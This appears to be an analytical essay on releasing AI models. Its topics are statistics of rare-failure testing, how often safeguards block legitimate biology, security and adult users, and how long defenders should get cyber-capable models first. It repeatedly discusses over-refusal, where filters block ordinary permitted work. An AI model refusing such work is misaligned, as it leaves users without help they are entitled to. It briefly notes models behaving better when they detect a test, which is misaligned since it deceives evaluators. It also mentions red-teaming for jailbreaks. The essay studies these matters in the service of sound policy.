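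A developer that patches its model every few days may never complete a 60-day trial of any one version. It would do better to release minor fixes together and interrupt the trial only for faults that can't wait.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Since direct counting takes so many conversations, researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from small tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. A query that gets a safe answer on one try might get a harmful one in 0.1% of attempts. They call this percentage the query's elicitation probability. It can differ between queries that would all look equally safe if the tester tried each one once.

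Researchers can test a few hundred or a thousand queries to forecast how likely the worst query among, say, 90,000 is to produce an unwanted response. They measure the probability *p* of that response for each test query and keep the ten highest values. They then convert each of these to a score, −log(−log *p*), because the highest scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line to 90,000 queries gives the forecast.

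To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query in much larger sets, then compared the forecasts with the actual worst query. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

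A factor of ten is a wide margin, the difference between a 6-day trial and a 60-day one in the table above. But a developer can still use the method to see when a release is likely to produce harmful answers despite a clean test of 1,000 queries. Jones and colleagues also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

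The method's main weakness is that the test queries have to resemble the later ones. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers, or users who start doing something new. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, a follow-up, found that the forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer direction. They can be too low when the test set misses a rare type of query that fails often, which would happen if a restriction kept such queries out of the trial.

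Another group of methods estimates how often a model fails by making the failure more common, then correcting for the increase. The tester creates a less safe version of the model and counts its failures, giving each one a weight. If that version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to write a particular harmful answer, the answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that this method matches direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and can estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

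*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a model fails when failures are rare. The researchers compare the model before and after safety training and exaggerate the difference in the unsafe direction until failures are frequent. They then use the slope of the failure rate at that point to estimate the original rate. In one test, the failure was a programming mistake that could leak a password-like secret, and measuring its rate directly took a few hundred thousand attempts. With about 1,000 labelled attempts, their method can estimate rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

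That is much better accuracy than Jones and colleagues achieved, but for an easier problem. Reichherzer and colleagues estimate how often a model fails on given prompts, but they don't estimate what millions of users will type. They also need the model's internal word probabilities, which outside testers usually can't get for a hosted model. And the less safe version may fail in different ways from the real one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the estimate can become very unstable or collapse if the less safe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the real model does.

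OpenAI has tried to predict more directly how models behave in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how the company's researchers replayed earlier users' conversations with a new model and counted the misbehaviour. They tested this on four GPT-5 models with about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, and for GPT-5.4 they committed to their predictions before looking at the real data. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than chance.

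This could shorten a waiting period considerably, because the developer gets some of the evidence before anyone uses the new model. It works best when people will use the updated model in the same way as before. If the developer is about to lift a block on biology questions, the old conversations will contain refusals where new ones would contain answers, and few users will have asked a follow-up question.

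### When software engineers stop testing

Software engineers faced this problem long before there were chatbots. One common approach assumes that a program starts with a certain number of faults and that each has the same chance of turning up in any week of testing. If there are *a* faults and testers find them at a rate *b*, the number found by time *t* is

*a*(1 − e^(−*bt*)).

If there are 40 faults and testers find each one at a rate of 0.1 a week, they find about four in the first week. After 20 weeks, about five faults remain, and testers will find, on average, about half a fault in the next week. The engineers stop when the harm they expect another week of testing to prevent is smaller than the loss from waiting, which is the earlier comparison of *f* with *c*.

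A stricter approach is to require a fixed number of failure-free uses, as in the rule of three. The engineers must choose this number in advance. Suppose a developer plans for three million clean conversations, sees one failure, and extends the trial to 4.7 million. This gives a model that fails once in a million conversations a second chance to pass, which raises its overall chance from 5% to nearly 8%. A developer that keeps extending trials until the results look good enough will eventually approve a model that fails too often.

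Both approaches fit AI models rather badly. A language model's faults aren't separate items that engineers can remove one by one, and training it out of one bad habit may create another. Conventional software often fails every time on an input that triggers a bug, so if it passes a test once, it will usually pass the same test again. A language model's output is partly random, so it can pass the same test 9,999 times and then fail. It may also behave better when it detects signs of a test, which conventional software doesn't do.

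The statistics also assume that test cases resemble real use. Kaur compared two popular safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This difference may not matter much for attacks, which the benchmarks are meant to imitate, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

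Even where the assumptions hold, some targets are too strict to verify by testing. Bishop and colleagues give the example of civil aviation, where a catastrophic failure should happen at most once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. Western aviation regulators require evidence that software makers followed strict engineering practices, rather than statistical proof that the software meets the target. Britain's nuclear regulator wants both good engineering and independent checks, including statistical tests.

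The worst kinds of AI misuse probably belong in the same category. Kaur calculates that a clean result from up to 100,000 independent tests can't double the odds of the safer hypothesis when the failure rate in question is below about one in 70,000. A larger benchmark therefore can't justify loosening a restriction on biological weapons research. The developer needs people who have broken similar safeguards to try to break this one and fail. It also needs reasons to think that a single break would not be enough to cause a disaster, such as a second layer of filters or monitoring that would catch the attacker in time.

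## What do users lose while a restriction stays?

Most people hardly notice a well-tuned safeguard. When Anthropic tested its latest filter for weapons-related requests on a month of Claude's traffic, the filter flagged about one query in 2,000. But a biologist who asked Fable 5 a professional question in June 2026 could expect a weaker model to answer nearly every time. The loss to legitimate users from one more day of restriction, *c*, includes both cases, but an average over all users almost completely hides the second.

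| What users lose | How to measure it | What this misses |
|---|---|---|
| Whole kinds of work, when the developer blocks a subject | Give the model a list of a profession's everyday tasks and count the refusals | How much each task matters |
| Single requests, when a filter blocks something legitimate | Have people review a random sample of blocked requests | Requests that users have given up making |
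| Protection, when they switch to a less guarded model | Loosen the filter for randomly chosen accounts and compare how many stay | Where the others went |
| Time, when research or security work has to wait | Compare similar projects with and without the model | Projects that nobody started |
| Equal access, when only approved customers get a capability | Compare approval rates and waiting times for different kinds of applicant | People who never applied |

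### How often do safeguards block legitimate requests?

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, which cover its constitutional classifiers. It trains these filters on artificial examples generated from written rules about what Claude may help with. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. That is 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The filters also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, which eventually leads to higher prices or tighter usage caps for users.

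The next version needed much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system. A probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier. The system then uses both scores together to determine whether to block the answer. Because a false alarm in the first stage leads only to a second check, the probe can use little computation and flag exchanges fairly readily. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%.

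Cunningham and colleagues ran this system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. In over 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak, so the low rate doesn't seem to come from a filter that lets everything through.

False refusals made up at most 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic describes that figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, which is not quite right, because Cunningham and colleagues counted all flagged queries and some may have been real attempts to get help with weapons. Anthropic also describes it as an 87% drop, but that is measured from the original system. The drop is about a third when measured from the previous generation, which refused 0.073% of traffic in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of four systems.

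The false-refusal rate is also higher per session than per query, because a session can contain several queries. If each session contains ten queries and the flags fall on them at random, a rate of 0.05% per query becomes about 0.5% per session. With a million legitimate sessions a day, the restriction would block about 5,000 of them a day, or 150,000 over 30 days.

In practice, some users will be flagged more often than others, because someone who works with pathogens will trigger the filter repeatedly. The 150,000 blocked sessions could belong to 150,000 people who each lose one, or to 5,000 people who each lose one every day for a month. Losing one session is a mild annoyance, but people who lose one every day can't rely on the product for their work. A developer that tracks only the average rate can't distinguish between these cases.

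When a session is blocked, Anthropic's newer models usually pass the request to a weaker model, so the user may lose only part of the answer's value. If the weaker model's answer is worth 80% as much, users lose about as much from 150,000 blocked sessions as from 30,000 with no answer at all. The 80% is made up, and the real figure could be close to zero for a hard research question. One flag can also affect more than one answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Even then the filter may fire again, because the original request is still in the conversation. The filter also checks files and search results, so users can trigger it with text they didn't write.

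### Biology and cybersecurity on current models

Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's filters much less precise than the ones Cunningham and colleagues describe. The filters include a "safety margin", blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. When Anthropic put Fable 5 back online in July, it said it had made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

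The company's average of under 5% of sessions doesn't show how much this affected specialists. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw Fable 5 switch to a weaker model on roughly 8% of tasks in a general test, mostly on science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. All three figures can be correct because most sessions involve neither biology nor cybersecurity.

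Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). It argues that the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter. This is a good argument if few users are biologists, since everyone else got the model sooner and biologists still had the older one. While the block was in place, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts and retrained the filter.

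As a result, biology blocks fell by 85% that August. If the filter blocked nearly every biology query at launch, it would still have blocked about one in seven after the update. Questions about symptoms and lab results mostly went through, but Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology research or drug development.

Anthropic did not publish how many dangerous requests the new filter let through. OpenAI published more complete figures in November 2026 for a filter that detects images of child sexual abuse. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, the new classifier flagged 48% fewer images in early testing but detected the same number of abusive ones, so a larger share of the images it flagged were abusive.

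Developers disclose even less about what users lose in cybersecurity. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It intends to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing, where a company pays somebody to attack its own systems. It also blocks "a large fraction" of low-risk dual-use requests as a safety margin, and tries to allow plainly defensive work such as fixing known flaws. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief said that legitimate prompts triggered the filter significantly more often than Anthropic's 5% would suggest, and that even terms central to routine defence could trigger it. The 5% counts every kind of block across all sessions, but the practitioner read it as a false-refusal rate, so the two observations don't conflict.

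Developers' error counts can miss false refusals in these same categories. If a filter blocks an authorised penetration test, it has done what Anthropic designed it to do, so the block isn't counted as a mistake, even though it is a false refusal to the tester. A developer could therefore reduce its cyber filter's error rate to zero and still block all penetration testers.

On Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges for biology requests that its filters block before any output, but not for cyber requests blocked at the same point. It can therefore charge a biologist for a legitimate question that its filters block. Anthropic says it charges in the categories where false positives are rarest, so its cyber filters must make more mistakes than its biology filters.

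OpenAI expects the automated checks on its specialist cyber models to affect "only a small portion of traffic", but it gives no rate and concedes that they may flag legitimate research. A flagged user can lose more than a single answer, because OpenAI may limit access to the model while it reviews the activity. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than its predecessor and also handles unsafe ones better. It bases this on deliberately challenging requests, so the results don't show how often the model refuses ordinary users' harmless requests.

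### Delayed work and approved customers

A restriction usually delays research by less than its own length, because researchers have other ways to work. Suppose a project takes 100 days without a model and 80 days with it, and the restriction covers the first 60 days. The team completes 60% of the work without the model and the remaining 40% in 32 days with it, so the project finishes on day 92, 12 days later than it would have without the restriction. If only the restricted model can do the work, the project is delayed by the full 60 days.

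AI researchers face such restrictions too. Anthropic's Fable models and Opus 5.5 have filters for a small set of tasks in developing frontier language models. After Fable 5's launch, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) argued that concentrating these capabilities slows scientific and technological progress. By the arithmetic above, the slowdown depends mostly on how good the unrestricted tools are. For most research, those tools wouldn't be far behind the frontier, since the weaker models that take over were among the best available a few months earlier.

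Developers try to reduce these losses by exempting people they have vetted, but this creates a different loss because access then depends on the developer's approval. At launch, the exemptions for Mythos 5 covered the Glasswing partners, the US government and approved biology researchers, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic has since opened a verification programme for life-science organisations. OpenAI accepts applications from eligible researchers at approved organisations. Companies with its trusted cyber access can't extend that access to their customers.

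An independent biologist has no organisation to apply for access through. A small laboratory might qualify but lose weeks to the paperwork, while a rival with a compliance department is already working. Defenders can lose even more, since attackers don't wait for approval. Developers could fairly easily make these losses visible by publishing how many applicants they accept, how long decisions take, and how both differ between large and small organisations.

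### ChatGPT's adult mode

The restrictions on emotional and sexual conversations in ChatGPT affect far more people than the ones on biology. OpenAI tightened them in 2025 because it was worried about users in mental distress. That October, Sam Altman said this caution had made ChatGPT less useful to many people who had no such problems. He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious mental health issues and could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. The company also planned to allow erotica for verified adults from December.

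Altman offered no test results with the announcement, though OpenAI published some that month. It compared ChatGPT's default model, as updated on 3 October, with the August version on new tests for mental health and unhealthy emotional dependence on the chatbot. The tests measured how often the model avoided answers that OpenAI's policies forbid. The results help show whether the new model responded better to vulnerable people under the existing rules. They are much weaker evidence for relaxing those rules, because an answer no longer counts as a failure once the developer permits it. To test the relaxation itself, OpenAI would have had to try the looser version on some adults and track the effects on them over weeks or months.

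The plan also depended on telling adults from children. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that predicts a user's age from signals such as conversation topics and patterns of use. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* reported that some adults soon complained that the system had classified them as teenagers. A misclassified adult faces the limits for teenagers on every request, which is another kind of false refusal.

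The launch had already slipped by then. Shrivastava reports in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again* that Altman had declared a "code red" in December and told teams to concentrate on the core product until the first quarter of 2026. In March, OpenAI postponed adult mode again, saying that it wanted to work on higher priorities for more users and that it needed more time to get the experience right. Later that month, it put the mode on indefinite hold.

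Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that Ryan Beiermeister, then OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against the plan, and that investors were worried too. They had just watched xAI face bans in some places and threats of legal action after users of its chatbot Grok, which has looser rules, made sexualised images of real people, including some who appeared to be minors.

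In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and the existing limits on erotica remained. Nearly 11 months had passed since Altman's announcement, longer than OpenAI withheld GPT-2. OpenAI's public reasons for the delay were mostly about priorities, and it never named a test that the mode had failed or would have to pass. Users who wanted the mode therefore could not tell whether they were waiting for safety work or for a product team to find time.

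Some users could switch to Grok, though it is unclear how many did. A user who switches loses less from ChatGPT's restriction, but also gives up whatever protection ChatGPT would have provided, such as a better response if the conversation turns to self-harm.

For teenagers, OpenAI added restrictions instead of relaxing them. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a version that avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings. Separating teenagers from adults makes sense because a single rule has to be either too strict for adults or too loose for children, but the separation works only as well as OpenAI can predict users' ages.

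The advocacy group Common Sense Media tested that prediction by sending 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. The testers mentioned homework and middle school, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the ages, but the accounts never switched to the teen version, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. The system may do better with real teenagers, who leave a longer history than a week of test prompts, but an adult mode that relied on it would probably still have reached quite a few children.

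### GPT-6 for free users

OpenAI was less hesitant about GPT-6. It extended the model to free users in October 2026, a month or two after Astra's first release, even though the model's system card recorded lower scores on some tests for under-18s than the August models. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) had introduced those earlier models, including a new default for free users. In September, OpenAI had claimed that Astra applied age-appropriate limits more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol, but the improvement evidently did not extend to every test and model.

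A lower score doesn't measure how many more teenagers will get a harmful answer. OpenAI cautioned in GPT-5.6's system card that it builds its main safety tests from difficult cases that existing models handled badly, so their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. If the tests for under-18s work the same way, a drop is concerning because it shows that the model got worse on hard cases, but the change in everyday use could be tiny. The scores also describe a model that has been told it is talking to a minor, and a 13-year-old on an adult account doesn't get the limits meant for minors.

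Waiting would also have had a drawback, because free users would have kept an older model and, by OpenAI's account, Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk situations. But OpenAI already gives recognised teenagers a separate version of ChatGPT, so it could have left those accounts on the August model until the scores recovered and given adults GPT-6. Only the teenagers would have lost any quality, for a few weeks.

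### How far does user demand justify lifting a limit?

Developers often cite users' wishes when they loosen a restriction, as Microsoft did when it raised Bing Chat's turn limit. Complaints help developers find false refusals, since the people blocked know best what they were trying to do. But they are a poor measure of how much users lose, because an angry post takes a minute to write whether the user lost a joke or a month of research. Some users who lost a great deal will cancel their subscription without complaining.

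An experiment would give a better estimate of what users lose. The developer could loosen a limit for a random tenth of eligible accounts, then compare how much work those users complete and how many keep paying with the results for the other accounts. It could also ask people what discount they would accept to keep the limit. A large difference between the groups would mean that users value the change. A popular change isn't necessarily urgent, though. OpenAI postponed adult mode because it judged that other improvements would matter to more people.

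Even a perfect measure of what users want leaves out everyone else. The people in Grok's sexualised images included women who had not consented, some of whom may never have used Grok. The users who made those images got what they asked for, so a satisfaction survey would have counted each image as a success. The attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging, according to The Indian Express, that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. If that is true, some of the victims had never used ChatGPT.

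The omission can also make a restriction seem less harmful than it is. A patient who would benefit from a drug isn't a user of Fable 5 and won't complain to Anthropic that a filter slowed the research. For biology and security work, the benefits to outsiders could easily exceed what users would pay, so user demand would understate the case for loosening the filter. For erotica, nearly all the benefit goes to the user. A developer that ranks its restrictions by how many complaints they draw would probably lift them in the wrong order.

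## How long should defenders have a model before everyone else?

A defender-first window is a period in which selected defenders, such as software maintainers, have an AI model that the public does not. Three papers from 2026 model how long it should last. The best window is 12 or 24 weeks in the first and 1.72 years in the second, while the third gives conditions but no number. These figures rest on assumptions that nobody has been able to check. The papers' models are more useful for estimating what a given window will achieve. In those estimates, how fast defenders install fixes matters about as much as how long the window lasts.

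### Deadlines for software flaws

Security researchers have faced a similar problem for decades. If they publish a software flaw immediately, attackers learn about it before the vendor has a fix. If they keep it secret indefinitely, the vendor has little reason to hurry, and users stay exposed to anyone else who finds it.

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a software vulnerability should be kept from the public. A planner acting in the public interest sets this protected period, and the vendor then decides when to release a patch. The best period is somewhere between zero and unlimited, because the vendor needs time to write a patch but releases it later if there is no deadline.

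In practice, 90 days became the norm. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to release a fix and publishes the details 30 days after the fix comes out, so that users have time to install it. Before the team set deadlines, many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 85% of the flaws it reported within 90 days, or 97% including those that needed a 14-day extension. Google has made longer exceptions in only ten cases. The longest was 216 days, for the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the deadline is seven days.

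More capable AI has not changed Google Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline so far. The team's *Reporting Transparency* page lists flaws that it reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. But since July 2025, the team has also announced each report within about a week of making it, without giving technical details (Willis, 2025). SecurityWeek reports that this should help vendors that build on a supplier's software adopt the supplier's patches sooner.

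*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) argues that disclosure deadlines work only if attackers don't already know the flaw, the vendor patches it before attackers rediscover it, and users have time to update before somebody turns the published patch into an attack. AI makes each condition less likely to hold. Turning a patch into an attack used to take days or weeks and now takes hours, so a 30-day period for installing patches protects users less than it once did.

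An earlier model, *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, found that disclosing a flaw can be the best policy only when attackers can find new flaws easily. Landolt and colleagues consider the extreme case. If AI makes finding flaws almost effortless, attackers will find the flaw whether or not anyone discloses it, so controlling disclosure no longer gives defenders a lead. Defenders can still get a lead by having a better AI model than the attackers.

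### A race between a patch and an attack

In Landolt and colleagues' model, the developer moves first. It decides how many weeks defenders will have the new AI model while attackers have only the previous one. It can also release the new AI model to both sides at once or to nobody.

A defender and an attacker then race over a few flaws for up to 48 weekly rounds. In each round, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take nine weeks to install it everywhere. The attacker has to find the flaw and build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, and can then attack every week. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also work backwards from it to an exploit. Each attack does damage equal to the share of systems that still lack the patch.

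Each side's chance of completing a step in a given week depends on which model it has. With Mythos Preview, the estimated chances are 31% for finding a flaw, 26% for building an exploit, 31% for writing a patch and 37% for testing it. With its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, they are 22%, 14%, 24% and 29%. Shipping a finished patch always takes one week. A step with a weekly chance *p* takes 1/*p* weeks on average, so adding up the steps gives the average time each side needs for a single flaw.

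| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| The defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the new model speeds both up, but the attacker's lead grows from about one and a half weeks to three, because the defender has more steps to complete. The patch comes first only when the defender alone has the model. (These averages leave out exploits that the attacker derives from a patch.)

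Landolt and colleagues find the same pattern when they solve the whole race by working backwards from the last week, so that each side always makes its best move. When both sides upgrade from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent and the defender is barely better off. When only the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has Opus 4.6, attacks fall by about a quarter compared with a release to both.

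The developer's best window is the one that maximizes the defender's gain minus the loss from waiting. With two flaws, this is 24 weeks. With one flaw, the median is 12 weeks, and most simulations fall between 9 and 15 weeks.

### How firm is the 24-week figure?

The answer depends on how much society is assumed to lose while the public goes without the model. Landolt and colleagues could not measure this loss, so they tried a range of values and settled on 0.05 units a week, where one unit is the damage from one week's attack on a single flaw that nobody has patched. They therefore assume that withholding the model from everyone else for a week does only a twentieth as much harm as that attack. This value lies in the range where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum.

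Over 24 weeks, the loss from waiting adds up to 1.2 units, and the defender gains 3.48 units compared with an immediate release. Nobody has data that would rule out a weekly loss above about 0.145 units, roughly three times the assumed value. With a loss that high, a 24-week window would be worse than no window, although a shorter one might still be worthwhile.

The number of flaws matters because the defender can take only one step a week. A second flaw doubles the work, which probably explains most of the jump from 12 weeks to 24. Taken literally, this would mean a window of many years for a program with hundreds of flaws. Real defenders work on many flaws at once, but the calculation becomes too large with more than three flaws.

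The success rates are estimates too. Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and gave all five the same benchmark results and developers' reports. Each estimated how likely a model was to complete each step in a week. To test how much errors in these estimates mattered, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of rates from their spread. A head start for defenders was the best policy in 95% of the draws for Mythos Preview. But five copies of one model given the same evidence are likely to make the same mistakes, so their disagreement probably understates the uncertainty.

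Landolt and colleagues say that their model identifies a good strategy, not a precise duration. Their case for some head start is much stronger than their case for 24 weeks, but even the stronger case assumes that attackers can't get the new AI model, or anything like it, until the developer lets them.

Anthropic's window for this model is hard to compare with theirs because the public got Fable 5 after about two months, at the short end of the one-flaw range, but with most hacking requests blocked. In the race between defenders and attackers, the window closes when attackers can use the new hacking abilities. By that definition, it was still largely open in November, after seven months.

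### Who does a restriction delay?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) drops the assumption that attackers have to wait for the developer to release a model. A well-funded attacker might steal the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable model from another country, but a small hospital's security team usually can't do the same. Restricting a model delays only people who have no alternative, so it can delay defenders longer than the attackers it is supposed to stop.

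In the model, each group has a constant daily chance of obtaining a substitute. Commey's starting values imply an average wait of 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. After a year of restriction, an attacker would have a substitute with 61% probability and a defender with 50%. Immediate release would have raised both to 100%, adding 39 percentage points for attackers and 50 for defenders.

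These values are illustrative, and some other values reverse the result. If attackers would otherwise wait five years on average for the capability and defenders eight months, a release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers' access as to defenders' over the first year. Opportunistic attackers, who have little money or skill, have almost no other route to the capability, so a restriction keeps nearly all of it from them.

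Defenders sometimes find a substitute for a restricted model. When OpenAI's test agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026, the site's security team had more than 17,000 recorded actions to analyse. Hosted commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, and this restriction delayed the team in the middle of the attack. The team reduced the delay by finishing the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines.

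Commey then compares four policies: keeping the model under control indefinitely, giving it to selected defenders before publishing the weights, publishing the weights immediately with safeguards, and publishing them with hardly any. With the starting values, the best policy is to give defenders the model 1.72 years before publishing the weights. This policy scores −1.067 on a made-up scale of social welfare, narrowly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards at −1.112. Indefinite control scores −1.459.

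The 1.72-year result should not guide release dates. Commey allowed windows of up to two years and warns that a result so close to this limit isn't a recommendation. Most of the inputs are also illustrative. For some input values, the best window is either a few days or close to two years, and both are only slightly better than no window. Across 2,048 combinations of inputs, a defender-first window was the best option in 31% and immediate publication with safeguards in 44%, but these shares changed considerably when Commey widened or narrowed the input ranges.

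Publication in this model also means releasing the weights openly, which a developer can't undo. A hosted release with a working cyber filter gives attackers much less help, so a developer planning one would have less reason to make everyone else wait.

### Liability and attackers who hurry

A window helps only if defenders use it. In Arora, Telang and Xu's model, the deadline creates the pressure to act. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) looks at liability, or how much of the harm from a breach the defender has to pay for. In its model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one flaw. The window gives the bank time to search before the attack begins, and the bank's liability determines how hard it searches.

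Making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it. If the attacker expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly, the attacker will hurry to find one first. The bank then has to spend more for the same protection, and the extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents.

A longer window makes high liability more useful, because the bank can do more of its work before the attacker gets access to the model. In the main case Gans analyses, where the bank starts with little exposure, full liability is best once the window is long enough.

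A shorter window is better when keeping the model from everyone else does enough harm. Gans finds that it can then make sense to shorten the window and reduce liability together. If a government made banks fully liable but gave them only two weeks with a new model, banks and attackers could both rush to spend a lot. Gans also finds that better search tools for both sides make staged access worthwhile in more cases but don't necessarily make the best window longer, perhaps because banks also finish their own searches faster.

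*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives a formula for how much effort an attacker puts into finding a flaw before the defender does. Suppose, in some convenient units, that the attacker gives up once the defender's rate of finding flaws reaches 100. When the defender's rate is 1, the attacker puts in 9 units of effort and wins the race for a flaw 90% of the time. At a rate of 25, the attacker's effort peaks at 25 units, but it wins only half the time. At 64, it puts in 16 units and wins 20% of the time. So the attacker speeds up at first as defence improves, but its chance of winning falls throughout. The problem Gans raises is that the improvement may cost the bank more than it is worth.

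### What are the chances of a head start?

Commey also gives a formula for the chance that a defender-first window works at all. It works for a given defender if that defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, so that they need 1/μ years on average. Let λ be the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ the length of the window in years. If both rates are constant, the chance of success is

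μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The first part is the chance that the defender would finish before the attacker if there were no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one of them finishes before the window closes.

Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, which means an average deployment time of 146 days. The first row of the table uses his value for attackers, λ = 0.95. The other rows use average waits of seven months and four months, and a four-month wait means λ = 3.

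| Attackers' average wait for a substitute | 60 days | 90 days | 168 days | One year | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months | 31% | 42% | 58% | 70% | 72% |
| 7 months | 30% | 38% | 51% | 58% | 59% |
| 4 months | 27% | 34% | 42% | 45% | 45% |

With a 60-day window, roughly what the public waited for Fable 5, defenders get a head start about 30% of the time, regardless of how quickly attackers find substitutes within this range. Longer windows help much more when substitutes are slow to appear. If attackers wait four months for a substitute on average, extending the window from 168 days to a year raises the chance of a head start by only three percentage points, and no window raises it above about 45%.

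Faster deployment raises this ceiling. Landolt and colleagues use 63 days as the software sector's average time to fix a flaw. If defenders could deploy that quickly, and attackers waited 12.6 months on average, a 60-day window would succeed 58% of the time, the same as a 168-day window when defenders need 146 days. If attackers waited four months on average, the 60-day window would succeed 50% of the time, which defenders who need 146 days couldn't match with any window. The 63-day average probably understates the time defenders would need, because it covers flaws they already know about and excludes the time spent searching with a new model.

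The formula can also produce a rough best length. Each extra day of the window adds less than the one before. With a four-month average wait, the first day adds 0.68 percentage points to the chance of success, the 60th adds 0.28 and the 168th about 0.05. The developer should stop when the next day's gain is no longer worth its cost. If a head start is worth *B* times as much as a year of delay costs, this happens after

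ln(μ*B*)/(μ + λ) years.

With an average wait of four months, the best window is 61 days when *B* is 1 and 134 days when *B* is 3. With an average wait of 12.6 months, those windows lengthen to 97 and 213 days. Nobody knows *B* for a real model, but the window grows more slowly than *B*, so a rough guess may be enough to choose between two months and a year.

The formula makes short windows look better than they are, because it gives defenders the same chance of finishing on the first day as on any other. But defenders need some minimum time to learn the tool, find flaws and test patches. If nobody could finish in less than 90 days, a 60-day window would end before any defender had finished.

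The 58% chance of deploying in time also applies only to defenders who receive the model. S&P Global reported that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to 40 selected companies, including just one bank, JPMorgan Chase. Eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May. If the recipients looked after a third of the systems at risk, that chance would mean protecting about 19% of all at-risk systems. Giving more defenders the model could easily help more than a longer head start, though each new recipient is another possible source of a leak.

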